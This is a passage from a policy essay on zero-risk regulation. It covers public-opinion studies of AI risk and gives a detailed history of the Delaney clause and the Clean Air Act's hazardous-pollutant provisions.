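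Trust may also matter more than worry. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) analyses answers from 5,255 Americans to a Pew Research Center survey. People who worried more about AI generally saw more serious hazards on the road, but how they compared AI drivers with human ones depended on trust rather than worry. Public First (2025) found a smaller gap in perceptions in areas where self-driving cars already operate, and suggests that familiarity reduces worry. That is possible, but companies may also have started where people were already less worried.

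Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most Americans would want a person to help read medical scans even if AI were proven to be more accurate. A stricter limit on errors would do little for these people, but they might be more satisfied by a rule requiring a doctor to review every scan, even if it led to slightly more mistakes.

### Experiments that vary the message or the rule

Polls differ in their questions, samples and dates, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. For example, in an earlier round of the Australian survey SARA, which *Australians are concerned about AI risks* describes, about one in three people thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 25% saw a risk of extinction within 20 years. The shorter period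 might explain the lower figure, but so might the wording or the people who took part. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different versions of a message or policy.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others saw items about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated what AI could do, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

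The stories about survival raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Effects on concern about present harms were inconsistent. In the second experiment, people who had read about threats to survival rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

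News coverage can change what people believe about the danger of AI, at least for a few minutes, but this doesn't establish that it also makes them want stricter rules. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI policies in their second experiment, but their main article focuses on beliefs and doesn't report the policy results.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people to see which might move them to act. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses an American poll of 3,008 registered voters that fits this finding. In the poll, 27% thought that AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. If legislators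 mostly hear from people who have been moved to act, the pressure for absolute safety may come more from parents than from people who fear extinction. The Greensboro shoppers with young children were also willing to pay the most to reach zero risk, but Trippenbach and colleagues did not test whether messages about children lead people to demand zero risk.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), included 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war, and chose one proposal from each pair. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or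 international.

People chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed at innovation. The proposals' other two features made about a quarter as much difference. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it was so small that it could have been due to chance. It was also stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable.

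The 12-point gap slightly understates the preference for safety when people had to give something up, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. When one proposal offered safety and the other innovation, people must have chosen safety roughly 60% of the time, which is a clear preference. But they still chose innovation in about four cases out of ten, perhaps because they liked who would write the rules or where the rules would apply. If most respondents had regarded any loss of safety as unacceptable, they would have chosen safety far more often. However, the proposals promised only to "strengthen" safety, and Lundgren and Tallberg never varied by how much.

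### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies randomly assigns people to hear a demand for either "guaranteed" safety or a risk below a stated level and then measures which rules they choose. Researchers could run such an experiment fairly cheaply.

In one possible experiment, researchers would give three groups the same short article about a new AI system, changing only what campaigners demand. The first group would read a call for a guarantee that the system is safe, the second a call for a yearly risk of catastrophe below one in a million, and the third no demand. Everyone would then choose between the same four rules: a ban, a requirement to prove that there is no risk, a numerical limit on risk, and a duty to take all reasonable precautions. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points.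 If the first group chose the no-risk rule much more often than the second, the wording of public demands would be affecting which rules people want. If all three groups chose alike, legislators could pay less attention to how campaigners word their demands.

A second part would test whether zero itself has a special appeal. Participants would compare pairs of rules, as in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, but each rule would leave a stated risk of three, two, one or zero chances in 1,000 of a catastrophe over ten years. The researchers would also vary how long each rule would delay new medicines and other benefits, and whether the company or an independent body would check the system. Who checks the system matters because, according to Noetel, only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. If support rose by five points when the risk fell from three to two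 and again from two to one, but by 20 points when it fell from one to zero, people would be putting a special value on zero, as the Greensboro shoppers did.

Finally, the researchers would test what people think they are choosing. Before participants chose, the researchers would tell a random half of them that no company could prove a complete absence of risk, so the no-risk rule would keep every such system off the market. If support for the rule was much lower in that half, many people who supported it without being told this would have been hoping for safe AI rather than a ban. If support was about the same, most supporters would probably be content with a ban. After the choice, the researchers would ask everyone who picked the no-risk rule whether a system with a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe should pass. Anyone who said yes would want a very strict limit rather than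 zero risk.

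## How the Delaney clause was applied, bent and partly replaced

The Delaney clause, the 1958 ban on food additives that cause cancer, is still in force, but the FDA has seldom used it to refuse a substance. For animal drugs, packaging and contaminants, the FDA interpreted the law to allow small risks. Congress protected saccharin from a ban and later moved pesticides to a different standard. For colours and flavourings, the clause still applies as written, even to risks the FDA considers negligible.

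### The text and its trigger

James Delaney, a congressman from New York, led a two-year House inquiry into chemicals in food that ended in 1952. He wanted a flat ban on additives that cause cancer, partly because the FDA had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food. "That door should be slammed shut and locked," he told a House hearing, in a passage that a federal appeals court later quoted in *Les v. Reilly* (9th Cir. 1992).

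The Eisenhower administration's bill required only that additives be safe, and the FDA argued that this already ruled out carcinogens. According to the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), the House committee left Delaney's clause out of the bill it reported in July 1958, then added it in the two weeks or so before the floor debate, apparently to win his support.

Under the clause, no additive counts as safe "if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals that swallow it, or in other tests appropriate for judging food additives. Congress passed a nearly identical clause for colours in 1960 and another for animal drugs in 1968.

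The Delaney clause bans a substance once the FDA finds that it is an additive and that it causes cancer, regardless of the dose, the size of the risk or the benefits. Both findings leave room for judgement, as Merrill (1988) explains in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*. The FDA decides whether tumours in one sex of one species are enough, whether benign tumours count, and whether a laboratory's results are reliable. Merrill, who was the FDA's chief counsel from 1975 to 1977 and took part in some of the decisions he describes, suspects that officials have been readier to find that new additives cause cancer than that familiar ones do.

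The legal meaning of "additive" is also narrower than the everyday one. It excludes substances that experts generally recognise as safe, uses that the government approved before 1958, and pesticides on raw crops.

Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, defended the clause in 1960 testimony, which the D.C. Circuit quotes at length in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). His argument for a zero limit was that scientists could decide whether a substance caused cancer, but nobody yet knew how to set a safe dose of one that did. If scientists learned how, he said, the administration would ask Congress for the power to set limits.

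### Better chemistry and more animal tests

The clause's supporters expected it to affect few substances. Merrill cites a 1957 article by W.C. Hueper, a government cancer researcher who favoured a ban. Hueper named only four additives, eight food colours and three classes of contaminant as possible carcinogens. Over the next thirty years, two kinds of scientific progress made that list much longer.

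Chemists learned to detect smaller traces of chemicals in food. Until about 1955, a chemist who found less than 0.05 parts per million of a pesticide in food would usually report zero. FDA researchers who tested 120 foods between 1980 and 1982 found residues of 60 chemicals, 39 of them below that level, which a laboratory in 1955 would probably have missed. The law treats almost any substance as an additive if its intended use can foreseeably lead to it getting into food, so every improvement in detection could bring more substances under the clause.

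Meanwhile, toxicologists tested more chemicals on animals. The biochemist Bruce Ames counted about 200 that the National Cancer Institute had tested in eight years, and 60% of them caused cancer. The institute had picked chemicals that already looked suspicious and had given animals very high doses, so the share among all chemicals is probably much lower. Ames argued that even a share of 10% would be a problem for rules that assumed carcinogens were rare.

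Researchers also found natural carcinogens in grilled meat, mouldy peanuts and many ordinary plants. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated that diet causes nearly a third of cancers, but additives no more than 1%. So the clause came to cover more substances just as scientists grew less confident that such substances caused much cancer.

However, testing was patchy. In 1984, a National Academy of Sciences committee found no toxicity information for 46% of 8,627 chemicals used in food, and had enough to fully assess only 5%. An old, untested ingredient could stay on sale, while one that had caused a few tumours in a careful study could not.

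By 1988, the FDA had relied on the clause only four times to keep a substance out of food. Companies rarely asked the agency to approve additives known to cause cancer in animals. The agency usually looked for a way to avoid applying the clause to substances already in use.

### Animal drugs and the meaning of "no residue"

Congress created the first exception to the clause in 1962. Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, made cattle grow faster but also caused cancer. Companies whose DES the FDA had approved before 1958 could go on selling it, while the clause kept new competitors out. Congress corrected this by allowing a carcinogenic drug in animal feed if an FDA-approved test would find "no residue" in meat, milk or eggs.

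Representative Leonor Sullivan objected that later tests would find residues that the tests of 1962 missed. This had already happened with hormone-treated chickens, which the government had spent $10 million removing from the market. The House voted down her amendment, but her prediction proved correct for DES in beef liver. Early tests found no DES if farmers stopped using it 48 hours before slaughter, but a new test in 1971 found some. The FDA lengthened the interval to seven days, and chemists still found residues. They then used radioactive tracers and detected residues 120 days after farmers had implanted the drug. After years of litigation, the FDA withdrew its approvals of DES in 1979.

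This left the FDA to decide how sensitive tests should be in general. If it always required the most sensitive test, a better instrument might invalidate any approval. Requiring the same sensitivity for every drug would ignore that some carcinogens are far more potent than others. In 1973, the agency proposed basing the required sensitivity on risk. Officials would calculate the residue that gave consumers a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100 million, require a test that could detect that much, and disregard anything smaller. They relaxed the risk figure to one in a million in 1977. In *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, Cooper, the FDA's chief counsel from 1977 to 1979, describes how such steps made the agency more confident in using numerical risk estimates to make decisions.

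The FDA later went further and treated a detected residue as "no residue" if the risk was small enough. The Office of Legal Counsel rejected this in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995). It concluded that the FDA may consider risk when choosing a test and need not switch to a more sensitive one, but that the exception does not apply if the approved test finds any residue. The practical difference may be slight because, as the office concedes in a footnote, the FDA could get much the same result by approving a test that detects nothing below the level of significant risk.

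For animal drugs, then, Congress openly loosened the zero-risk standard, and the FDA quietly turned what remained into a risk threshold.

### What counts as an additive

For other substances, the FDA kept the ban but read its terms narrowly. Merrill gives the example of PCBs, industrial chemicals that cause cancer and had polluted rivers and fish. Factories that used PCBs could reasonably expect some to reach food, so on a literal reading PCBs were additives and the contaminated fish were illegal. The FDA decided that a substance with no function in food could not be an additive, so it could set limits for PCBs instead of banning them. It treated aflatoxins, carcinogens produced by mould on peanuts, in a similar way. It never explained why contaminated peanuts did not become illegal additives when a manufacturer put them in peanut butter.

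In 1973, the FDA proposed to allow selenium, a nutrient that livestock need, in animal feed. Selenium had caused liver tumours in laboratory animals, but only at doses high enough to damage the liver first. The FDA reasoned that a dose too low to cause the damage could not cause the cancer. Merrill calls this the first time the agency knowingly approved adding an animal carcinogen despite the clause, but nobody sued. The decision fitted Flemming's argument better than the clause's text, because scientists had found a dose they had good reason to think safe, which he had said they lacked. But Flemming had promised to take such discoveries to Congress, and the FDA acted on this one without doing so.

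The dyes Green No. 5 and Green No. 6 contained traces of a carcinogenic impurity, though neither dye caused cancer when tested whole. The FDA had usually refused such products, but in 1982 it announced that the clause applied only to the additive as a whole, and that it would judge impurities by their estimated risk. It estimated the risk from Green No. 6 at between one in 15 million and one in 150 million. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning for Green No. 5 in 1984.

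The FDA published most of these decisions and had a sensible reason for nearly all of them. A ban on PCBs in food, for example, could have closed fisheries over traces that a limit could control, without making anyone much safer. Even so, the decisions amounted to quietly abandoning the zero-risk standard for contaminants and impurities, because officials applied a test of significant risk while the text of the law stayed the same.

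### Saccharin

None of these arguments could exempt saccharin, the artificial sweetener in most diet drinks of the 1970s. A Canadian study found that it caused malignant tumours in male rats, and the cause seemed to be saccharin itself rather than an impurity. People consumed it directly, and the FDA had already classified it as an additive. The estimated lifetime risk was about one in 10,000, a hundred times the level the agency treated as significant for animal drugs. In April 1977, the FDA proposed banning it from food and drink.

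Consumers, manufacturers and doctors who treated diabetic children protested. Congress blocked the ban for two years, required a warning label, and had extended the moratorium four times by 1988. Some consumer advocates suspected that the FDA had invoked the clause to make it look ridiculous, since the agency could have based a ban on the ordinary safety requirement. Merrill thinks the agency was reluctant to invoke the clause but had run out of excuses not to. On this reading, officials learned that Congress would protect a popular product but would not rewrite the clause, so they would have to find any general solution themselves.

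Scientists later concluded that saccharin causes tumours in rats by a mechanism that does not operate in people, and Congress dropped the warning label in 2000. The mistake was to infer a risk to people from the rat study. Regulators relying on the same study would have made the same mistake under a standard that allowed a risk of one in a million instead of zero, because saccharin's estimated risk was one in 10,000.

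### Two dyes and the de minimis exception

In 1986, the FDA tried to create a general exception to the clause. It approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although it had found that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had put the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in 9 million for the red. The FDA argued that every agency has inherent authority to make an exception for trivial ("de minimis") risks, and that any lifetime risk below one in a million qualified.

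The two risks were less alike than this suggests. If all 240 million Americans of the time had used the orange dye throughout their lives, the expected number of cancers would have been

240,000,000 × 1/19,000,000,000 ≈ 0.013,

or about one chance in 80 of a single case. For the red dye, the same calculation gives about 27 cases over a lifetime. Both figures are upper limits, and far fewer people actually used the dyes.

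The consumer group Public Citizen challenged the approvals, and in 1987 the D.C. Circuit overturned them "with some reluctance". The judges agreed the risks were trivial. An industry group had calculated that eating one peanut with the permitted amount of aflatoxin once every 250 days carried a lifetime risk of one in a million, nine times the risk from the red dye. The judges also accepted that a strict ban could make people less safe. The law required zero risk only for cancer, so a manufacturer barred from using a dye with a cancer risk of one in 20 million might switch to another with a one in 10 million risk of poisoning.

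The judges nevertheless found no room for an exception. In the neighbouring paragraph of the statute, Congress had told the FDA to weigh exposure and other factors when judging dangers in general, but it had barred the agency from approving any dye it found to cause cancer. In 1960, some scientists had also asked the House committee to let the FDA permit minute amounts of carcinogens, and the committee had refused because this would weaken the clause. The judges thought the choice made some sense for colours, which Delaney had said were of no value except for "eye appeal". They said the FDA should go to Congress if the results were now undesirable.

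The government also argued that a dye does not "induce cancer" in the legal sense if its risk to people is trivial, even when it gives rats tumours. Justice Department lawyers reportedly pressed this argument on the FDA shortly before filing their brief. The court replied that the argument amounted to the same exception. If the court had agreed with the government, officials could have used the size of the risk to decide whether the clause applied, and the clause would have had no separate effect.

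The estimates Merrill collects show that the size of a substance's risk had little to do with whether regulators had banned it by the end of 1987.

| Substance | Estimated lifetime cancer risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saccharin | About 1 in 10,000 | Congress blocked the ban |
| Methylene chloride, used to decaffeinate coffee | At most 1 in 1 million | FDA kept its approval |
| Impurity in Green No. 6 | 1 in 15 million to 1 in 150 million | FDA approved the dye |
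| Red No. 19 | At most 1 in 9 million | Court overturned the approval |
| Orange No. 17 | At most 1 in 19 billion | Court overturned the approval |

Saccharin's estimated risk was almost two million times that of Orange No. 17. Bans depended on whether a substance had powerful supporters or fell under one of the exceptions.

### The Delaney paradox

Pesticides came under two standards. For raw crops, the EPA set limits by weighing health risks against the need for a plentiful and affordable food supply, and could allow carcinogens. Processed food could contain pesticide residue up to the raw-crop limit. If processing concentrated the residue above that limit, the pesticide counted as a food additive and the Delaney clause applied.

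Suppose the limit for a carcinogenic fungicide on grapes is 7 parts per million, and four kilograms of grapes make one kilogram of raisins. If the grapes contain 1 part per million, the raisins could contain 4, which is legal. If the grapes contain 3, the raisins could contain 12, and the clause forbids them, even though fresh grapes containing 7 are legal.

The National Research Council called this the Delaney paradox. Whether a residue concentrates during processing has little to do with how much cancer it causes, so the clause could ban a weak carcinogen in raisins while allowing a stronger one in a food where it did not concentrate. The effect spread to farms because EPA policy was to cancel the raw-crop limit of any pesticide that could not get a limit for processed food, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. This could keep a new fungicide with a tiny cancer risk off grapes altogether,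 while growers kept using an older, more dangerous product that the EPA had approved before anyone tested it properly.

In 1988, the EPA followed the FDA in announcing an exception for negligible risks. It used the exception to keep allowing four carcinogenic pesticides, benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, in foods such as raisins, tomato products and cottonseed oil. Environmental and labour groups joined a lawsuit, and in 1992 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the agency. The EPA had argued that Congress never meant to treat pesticides so rigidly. The judges pointed out that Aramite, which had prompted the clause, was a pesticide. They knew of the National Research Council's criticisms but wrote, "If there is to be a change, it is for Congress to direct."

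Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, argues that the paradox was mostly imaginary. Turner, a food lawyer and long-standing critic of the FDA, writes that the clause never banned all traces of carcinogenic pesticides in processed food, though newspapers often reported that it did. Congress had deliberately given raw and processed food the same limit. An environmental lawyer whom Turner quotes says that the EPA sometimes set raw-crop limits 100 times higher than actual residues, which left plenty of room for residues to become more concentrated during processing. If a processed food still exceeded the limit, the EPA could raise the limit, or the manufacturer could wash the crop better.

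The evidence supports him on the practical effects. The president of the American Farm Bureau Federation told senators that a "Delaney disaster" had begun for farmers. But a spokesman for the California Farm Bureau told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that farmers there did not use the four pesticides widely on crops grown for processing and could probably find alternatives. In 1994, the makers of mancozeb showed that washed raisins contained less of it than fresh grapes, and the EPA agreed that raisins needed no separate limit.

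Turner's argument doesn't remove the paradox, because a rule that depends on concentration still treats equal risks unequally. And if the EPA had raised the limits on grapes so that raisins could pass, it would have satisfied the clause by allowing more pesticide on fruit.

### What Congress traded in 1996

After the Ninth Circuit's decision, the EPA could no longer quietly make exceptions, and campaigners counted 35 pesticides that were about to become illegal. This gave farmers and chemical companies a reason to bargain. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 passed the House 417 to 0 and the Senate by unanimous consent.

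Industry got pesticide residues fully exempted from the Delaney clause. In return, consumer and environmental groups got a single, stricter health standard for raw and processed food. The old law let the EPA allow a dangerous residue on fresh fruit because farmers needed the pesticide, but the agency must now find a "reasonable certainty of no harm". The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* describes a remaining exception, which permits slightly higher residues if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater health risk or prevents a significant disruption of the food supply.

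"Reasonable certainty of no harm" sounds close to zero, but in practice it is a set of numerical tests. For carcinogens with no known safe dose, it means the lifetime risk of one in a million that Congress left to a House report. For other effects, the EPA starts with the highest dose that did no harm to animals and normally divides it by 100, because people may be more sensitive than animals and some people more sensitive than others. The Act adds a further factor of ten to protect infants and children, unless reliable data show that a smaller margin is safe. If rats tolerate 10 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of body weight each day, the permitted dose for people is

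10 ÷ 100 ÷ 10 = 0.01 milligrams per kilogram.

The EPA must also add up exposure from food, drinking water and household use, so a pesticide can fail even if the residue on each food is small.

Some campaigners thought this was a bad bargain. Food and Water, a group in Vermont, said that "No Cancer" was a better rallying cry than "A Little Bit of Cancer". The Act changed more than the clause had, though the group's point about campaigning is hard to dispute. The Act gave the EPA ten years to review 9,721 existing pesticide limits. By August 2006, the agency had reached decisions on about 99% of them. It recommended revoking about 3,200, changing about 1,200 and keeping the rest.

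Many of the 3,200 were for uses that manufacturers had already given up, so the number overstates how many dangerous uses the Act ended. Still, the looser standard led to far more decisions, probably because the 1996 Act required the EPA to look at every limit by a fixed date, whether or not anyone had complained. The Delaney clause did nothing until somebody found cancer in a test and made an agency act on the finding. The Delaney clause deserves some of the credit, because without the threat of a ban, industry would have had little reason to accept stricter limits on raw food.

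### Flavourings and Red No. 3

The 1996 Act left the clause in place for food additives, colours and animal drugs. A separate bill would have replaced zero with "negligible" risk for these too, but it never came to a vote in committee.

The clause can still force the FDA to act. In 2018, in response to petitioners, the agency withdrew approval for six synthetic flavourings that had caused cancer in animals, though it said they posed no risk to public health as people used them. The same chemicals occur naturally in foods such as basil, coffee and peppermint, which remain legal.

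Red No. 3, a cherry-coloured dye, took much longer. Male rats fed large amounts of it developed thyroid tumours, and in 1990 the FDA ended its use in cosmetics and in drugs applied to the skin. The agency said it would do the same for food, but the dye stayed legal there for another 35 years. Consumer groups petitioned the FDA in 2022, and in January 2025 the agency revoked approval for food and drugs taken by mouth. Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to comply and drug manufacturers until January 2028. In April 2025, the government asked food companies to move faster.

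In its order, the FDA explained that the dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal process that does not occur in people, and that it was acting because the clause required it to. If the agency is right, companies must change their products even though the ban will not prevent any cancers. The delay also shows that an absolute rule still depends on officials to enforce it. They could not legally make an exception for Red No. 3, but they got nearly the same result by doing nothing until someone petitioned them.

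### The case for keeping the clause

Turner's main argument for the clause is that elected legislators should decide whether people should put up with a harmful chemical. He says the word "safe" covers both this political question and the scientific question of whether the chemical does harm. Under the clause, scientists answer only the scientific question, because legislators have already answered the political one. When FDA officials ask for discretion over carcinogens, he argues, they are asking to settle a matter that thousands of cancer researchers have been unable to resolve.

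The FDA's record with more flexible rules gives Turner some support. The agency wrote to 900 scientists to draw up its first list of substances generally recognised as safe. Only 350 replied, and 194 of those endorsed the whole list. The agency dismissed some scientists' complaints about safrole, a flavouring, and cyclamate, a sweetener, and later had to act against both. Turner also doubts that regulators can measure a risk as small as one in a million, or work out what happens when people eat several such chemicals together.

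The separation between science and politics is less clean than he suggests. The selenium decision and the Justice Department's argument about the two dyes show that when officials can't choose the consequences of a finding, they have a motive to use their discretion over the finding itself. The separation did hold for the dyes, though. The FDA had said plainly that they caused cancer, and the court required it to accept the consequence set by the clause.

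It is harder to tell whether the clause has prevented any cancer. It is most likely to have done so by keeping out new additives, because a company that sees tumours in its own tests has little reason to apply for approval. But the ordinary requirement to prove safety would have stopped many of the same products. That requirement alone was enough to remove cyclamate from food in 1969, as Turner himself points out. Since the FDA began using numerical risk estimates, the only additives that the clause alone keeps out have been those whose risk the agency would estimate at below one in a million. Banning these prevents very few cancers if the estimates are roughly right, but if some are too low by a factor of a thousand, the clause may be doing considerable good that nobody can measure.

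## Why a very strict standard can produce few rules

The FDA could avoid the Delaney clause only by finding a reason it did not apply. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which Congress passed in 1970 to control hazardous air pollutants, was easier for the EPA to avoid. It was very strict, but it covered only the pollutants the EPA chose to list. By 1990 the EPA had listed eight, according to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992). It had set limits for seven of them, and only for some of their sources. It never regulated the eighth, coke oven emissions.

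Many critics blame the section's strictness for how few rules it produced, since it could be read as requiring zero emissions of any carcinogen. But the same Act has similarly absolute wording for common pollutants such as ozone, and the EPA has set and tightened limits for those. A good explanation has to account for both results.

### A strict duty with an optional trigger

The Senate's version of section 112 would have banned all emissions of a hazardous pollutant unless the EPA could show that something less than a ban was safe. House and Senate negotiators dropped the ban and told the EPA instead to set limits that provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". They did not say whether the agency could consider cost.

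A very strict standard is easy to apply to a pollutant with a known safe dose, because officials can set the limit a little below that dose. But the EPA assumed that any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk unless there was strong evidence otherwise. On that assumption, only a limit of zero is completely safe, and a factory that can't reach zero has to close.

Once the EPA listed a pollutant, it had 180 days to propose limits and another 180 days to finalize them. Existing plants then had 90 days to comply, or up to two years with a waiver. Citizens could sue if the agency missed its deadlines. The agency could drop a listed pollutant only by finding that the substance was "clearly" not hazardous, which Graham thought practically impossible. But the section set no deadline for listing a pollutant and didn't specify how much evidence a listing required. Citizens couldn't sue the agency for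 failing to list a pollutant, because listing was not a mandatory duty.

An official who listed a carcinogen might therefore face a court order a year later to shut down an industry, while asking for another study was much less risky.

### How the EPA avoided listing

In the early 1970s, the EPA listed asbestos, beryllium and mercury on fairly simple grounds, such as how severe their effects were and whether doctors had reported cases of disease. Graham writes that the agency then made listing much harder. By the early 1980s, staff had to write a full assessment of a pollutant's effects, including effects other than cancer, even when the evidence that it caused cancer was already strong. They took one to two years to write each assessment, and the agency's scientific advisers took another three to six months to review it. The EPA had drawn up a list of 37 priority pollutants in 1977. By June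 1983, it had begun assessments for 19 of them, and the advisers had approved two.

Graham, whose research the EPA partly funded, puts much of the blame on the statute, because five administrators with different politics had all done badly. President Carter's EPA listed three pollutants but issued no final limits. Under Anne Gorsuch, President Reagan's appointee, the agency went two years without listing a pollutant or proposing or issuing any limits.

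Even a listing didn't guarantee quick action. The EPA listed benzene in 1977 and issued its first final limits in 1984, after two environmental groups threatened to sue. It didn't regulate some sources of benzene because it judged their risk insignificant. A federal judge who reviewed the agency's record on hazardous pollutants in 1988 was reminded of the House of Peers in Gilbert and Sullivan's *Iolanthe*, which "did nothing in particular, and did it very well" (quoted in Goldstein and Carruth, 2003, *Implications of the Precautionary Principle for Environmental Regulation in the United States*).

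Eight pollutants would have looked less like a failure in 1970, when the Senate committee expected the section to cover "a limited number of pollutants" and named only four candidates. Scientists then identified many more possible carcinogens than legislators had expected, as also happened with the Delaney clause. By 1977, a House committee was complaining that the EPA had neglected serious hazards.

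*The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, written 16 years after section 112 became law, reports that environmental groups offered to accept limits based on the best available technology, instead of zero, if the EPA would list likely carcinogens broadly. Neither the agency nor Congress agreed. The offer suggests that even people who argued for zero in court thought a longer list would protect the public better.

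### The vinyl chloride case

When the EPA did regulate carcinogens, it did not set limits of zero. Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make plastics, and 4.6 million people lived near plants that emitted it. The EPA estimated that uncontrolled emissions would cause somewhere between less than one and 20 cancers a year among them. In 1976, it required plants to use the best available control technology, which it expected to cut emissions by 95%. If cancers fell in proportion, there would be at most

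20 × 0.05 = 1 a year.

The agency rejected a limit of zero for vinyl chloride because such a limit could close an entire industry to remove a risk of unknown size. It also worried that substitutes might be dangerous too.

The Environmental Defense Fund sued, then settled when the EPA agreed to propose tighter limits and a goal of zero emissions. The EPA published the proposal in 1977, took no final action for more than seven years, and withdrew it in 1985, partly because of the cost. The Natural Resources Defense Council then argued in court that the EPA must set the limit at zero when it can't find a safe level.

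In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1986), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the withdrawal, with one judge dissenting in part. Judge Robert Bork reasoned that if only health counted, any scientific doubt would lead to a limit of zero, and Congress would have had no reason to ask for the administrator's judgement. All eleven judges then reheard the case. Bork's 1987 opinion in the same case, written for a unanimous court, rejected both sides' readings of the law. He found strong evidence that Congress had considered requiring zero and decided against it. But he also held that the EPA could not simply require whatever the best technology achieved, without asking whether the result was safe.

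The court told the EPA to set limits in two steps. First, it must decide what level of risk is acceptable, considering only health. It may then set a stricter limit to allow for uncertainty, and at this step it may consider cost and technology. Suppose the EPA decides a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 is the most anyone should bear, and a plant exposes its nearest neighbour to a risk of 1 in 2,000. The plant must cut that risk by 80%, even if the cost forces it to close. Whether it must go further, perhaps to one in a million, depends partly on what the extra cut would cost.

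The ruling replaced the threat of a zero standard with a standard that allowed some risk, but it did not say how much. As Wichers and colleagues point out, this left the EPA with the same difficult choice that Congress had given it in 1970.

If the EPA had listed so few pollutants only because it feared a zero limit, it should have started listing more after 1987. But the total was still eight when Congress rewrote the section in 1990. This is only weak evidence that something besides strictness was slowing the agency down, because it needed two years to assess a pollutant and only three had passed.

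### What changed in 1990

Congress took the listing decision away from the EPA and wrote 189 hazardous pollutants into the Act. A Senate committee had gathered 224 candidates from three existing databases, and the EPA had then removed substances with low toxicity and low exposure and added several others. A company that wants a substance taken off the list must now provide adequate evidence that the substance can't reasonably be expected to do harm.

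The EPA now regulates in two phases. It first sets limits for each type of plant, based on the largest reduction in emissions that such plants can achieve, taking cost into account. Later, it assesses the remaining risk and must decide whether to tighten the limits, again applying the old "ample margin of safety" standard. Mank (1994) objected in *What Comes after Technology* that Congress had brought back essentially the approach that had failed before 1990.

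Wichers and colleagues warned in 1992 that the new programme might be no more effective than the old one. At least in its first phase, it produced far more rules. By the mid-2000s, the EPA had issued nearly a hundred sets of limits covering more than 170 types of industrial source, though many were late.

Goldstein and Carruth think this success had drawbacks. In 1984, the EPA had compared each major source of benzene by the amount it released, the leukaemia risk to its neighbours and the cost of controls, then regulated only some of them. After 1990, it had to require controls regardless of the degree of risk. Goldstein and Carruth argue that this draws attention away from the most dangerous chemicals and sources. They also think it discourages research into how harmful the listed chemicals are and whether the limits improve health. Once the EPA has written its rules, they add, companies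 can be discouraged from developing better controls.

They also criticise the programme's focus on individuals instead of whole populations. The second phase depends on the risk to the most exposed person, and a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million sets it in motion. Imagine a remote plant with one neighbour, who faces a risk of two in a million. Another plant, in a city, exposes a million people to a risk of 0.9 in a million each. The expected number of cancers is

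1 × 2/1,000,000 = 0.000002

for the remote plant and

1,000,000 × 0.9/1,000,000 = 0.9

for the city plant. Yet only the remote plant exceeds the level that triggers the second phase.

These are fair criticisms of a programme that regulates without first measuring risk. They don't show that the old section 112 protected people better, since it set no federal limits on most of the same chemicals as hazardous pollutants. But if the programme discourages research into its own benefits, we can't tell from the number of new rules how many cancers they prevented.

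### Whether overregulation causes underregulation

Mendeloff argued in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981) that American regulators were controlling a few toxic substances too strictly and many others too little, and that the overregulation helped cause the underregulation. He cited estimates that workplace limits on arsenic and benzene cost about $20 million for each cancer death they prevented. He thought an agency could prevent more deaths for the same money by issuing five rules a year that each cut exposure by 50% than by issuing one that cut it by 95%.

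Mendeloff gives several reasons why agencies tend to issue few strict rules. An agency needs stronger evidence to defend a strict rule in court, and industry is more likely to sue. Industry challenged every major workplace limit of the period except the one for the chemical acrylonitrile, which was less strict than was technically feasible. Officials may also delay because they want neither to close an industry nor to openly ignore the law. The lawyer David Doniger gave this explanation for the EPA's delay of almost three years over vinyl chloride. Finally, political support may run out as the total cost grows. Mendeloff suggests that many people would accept spending $1 billion a year to prevent 100 fatal cancers but would balk at spending $100 billion to prevent 10,000, although the cost per cancer prevented is the same.

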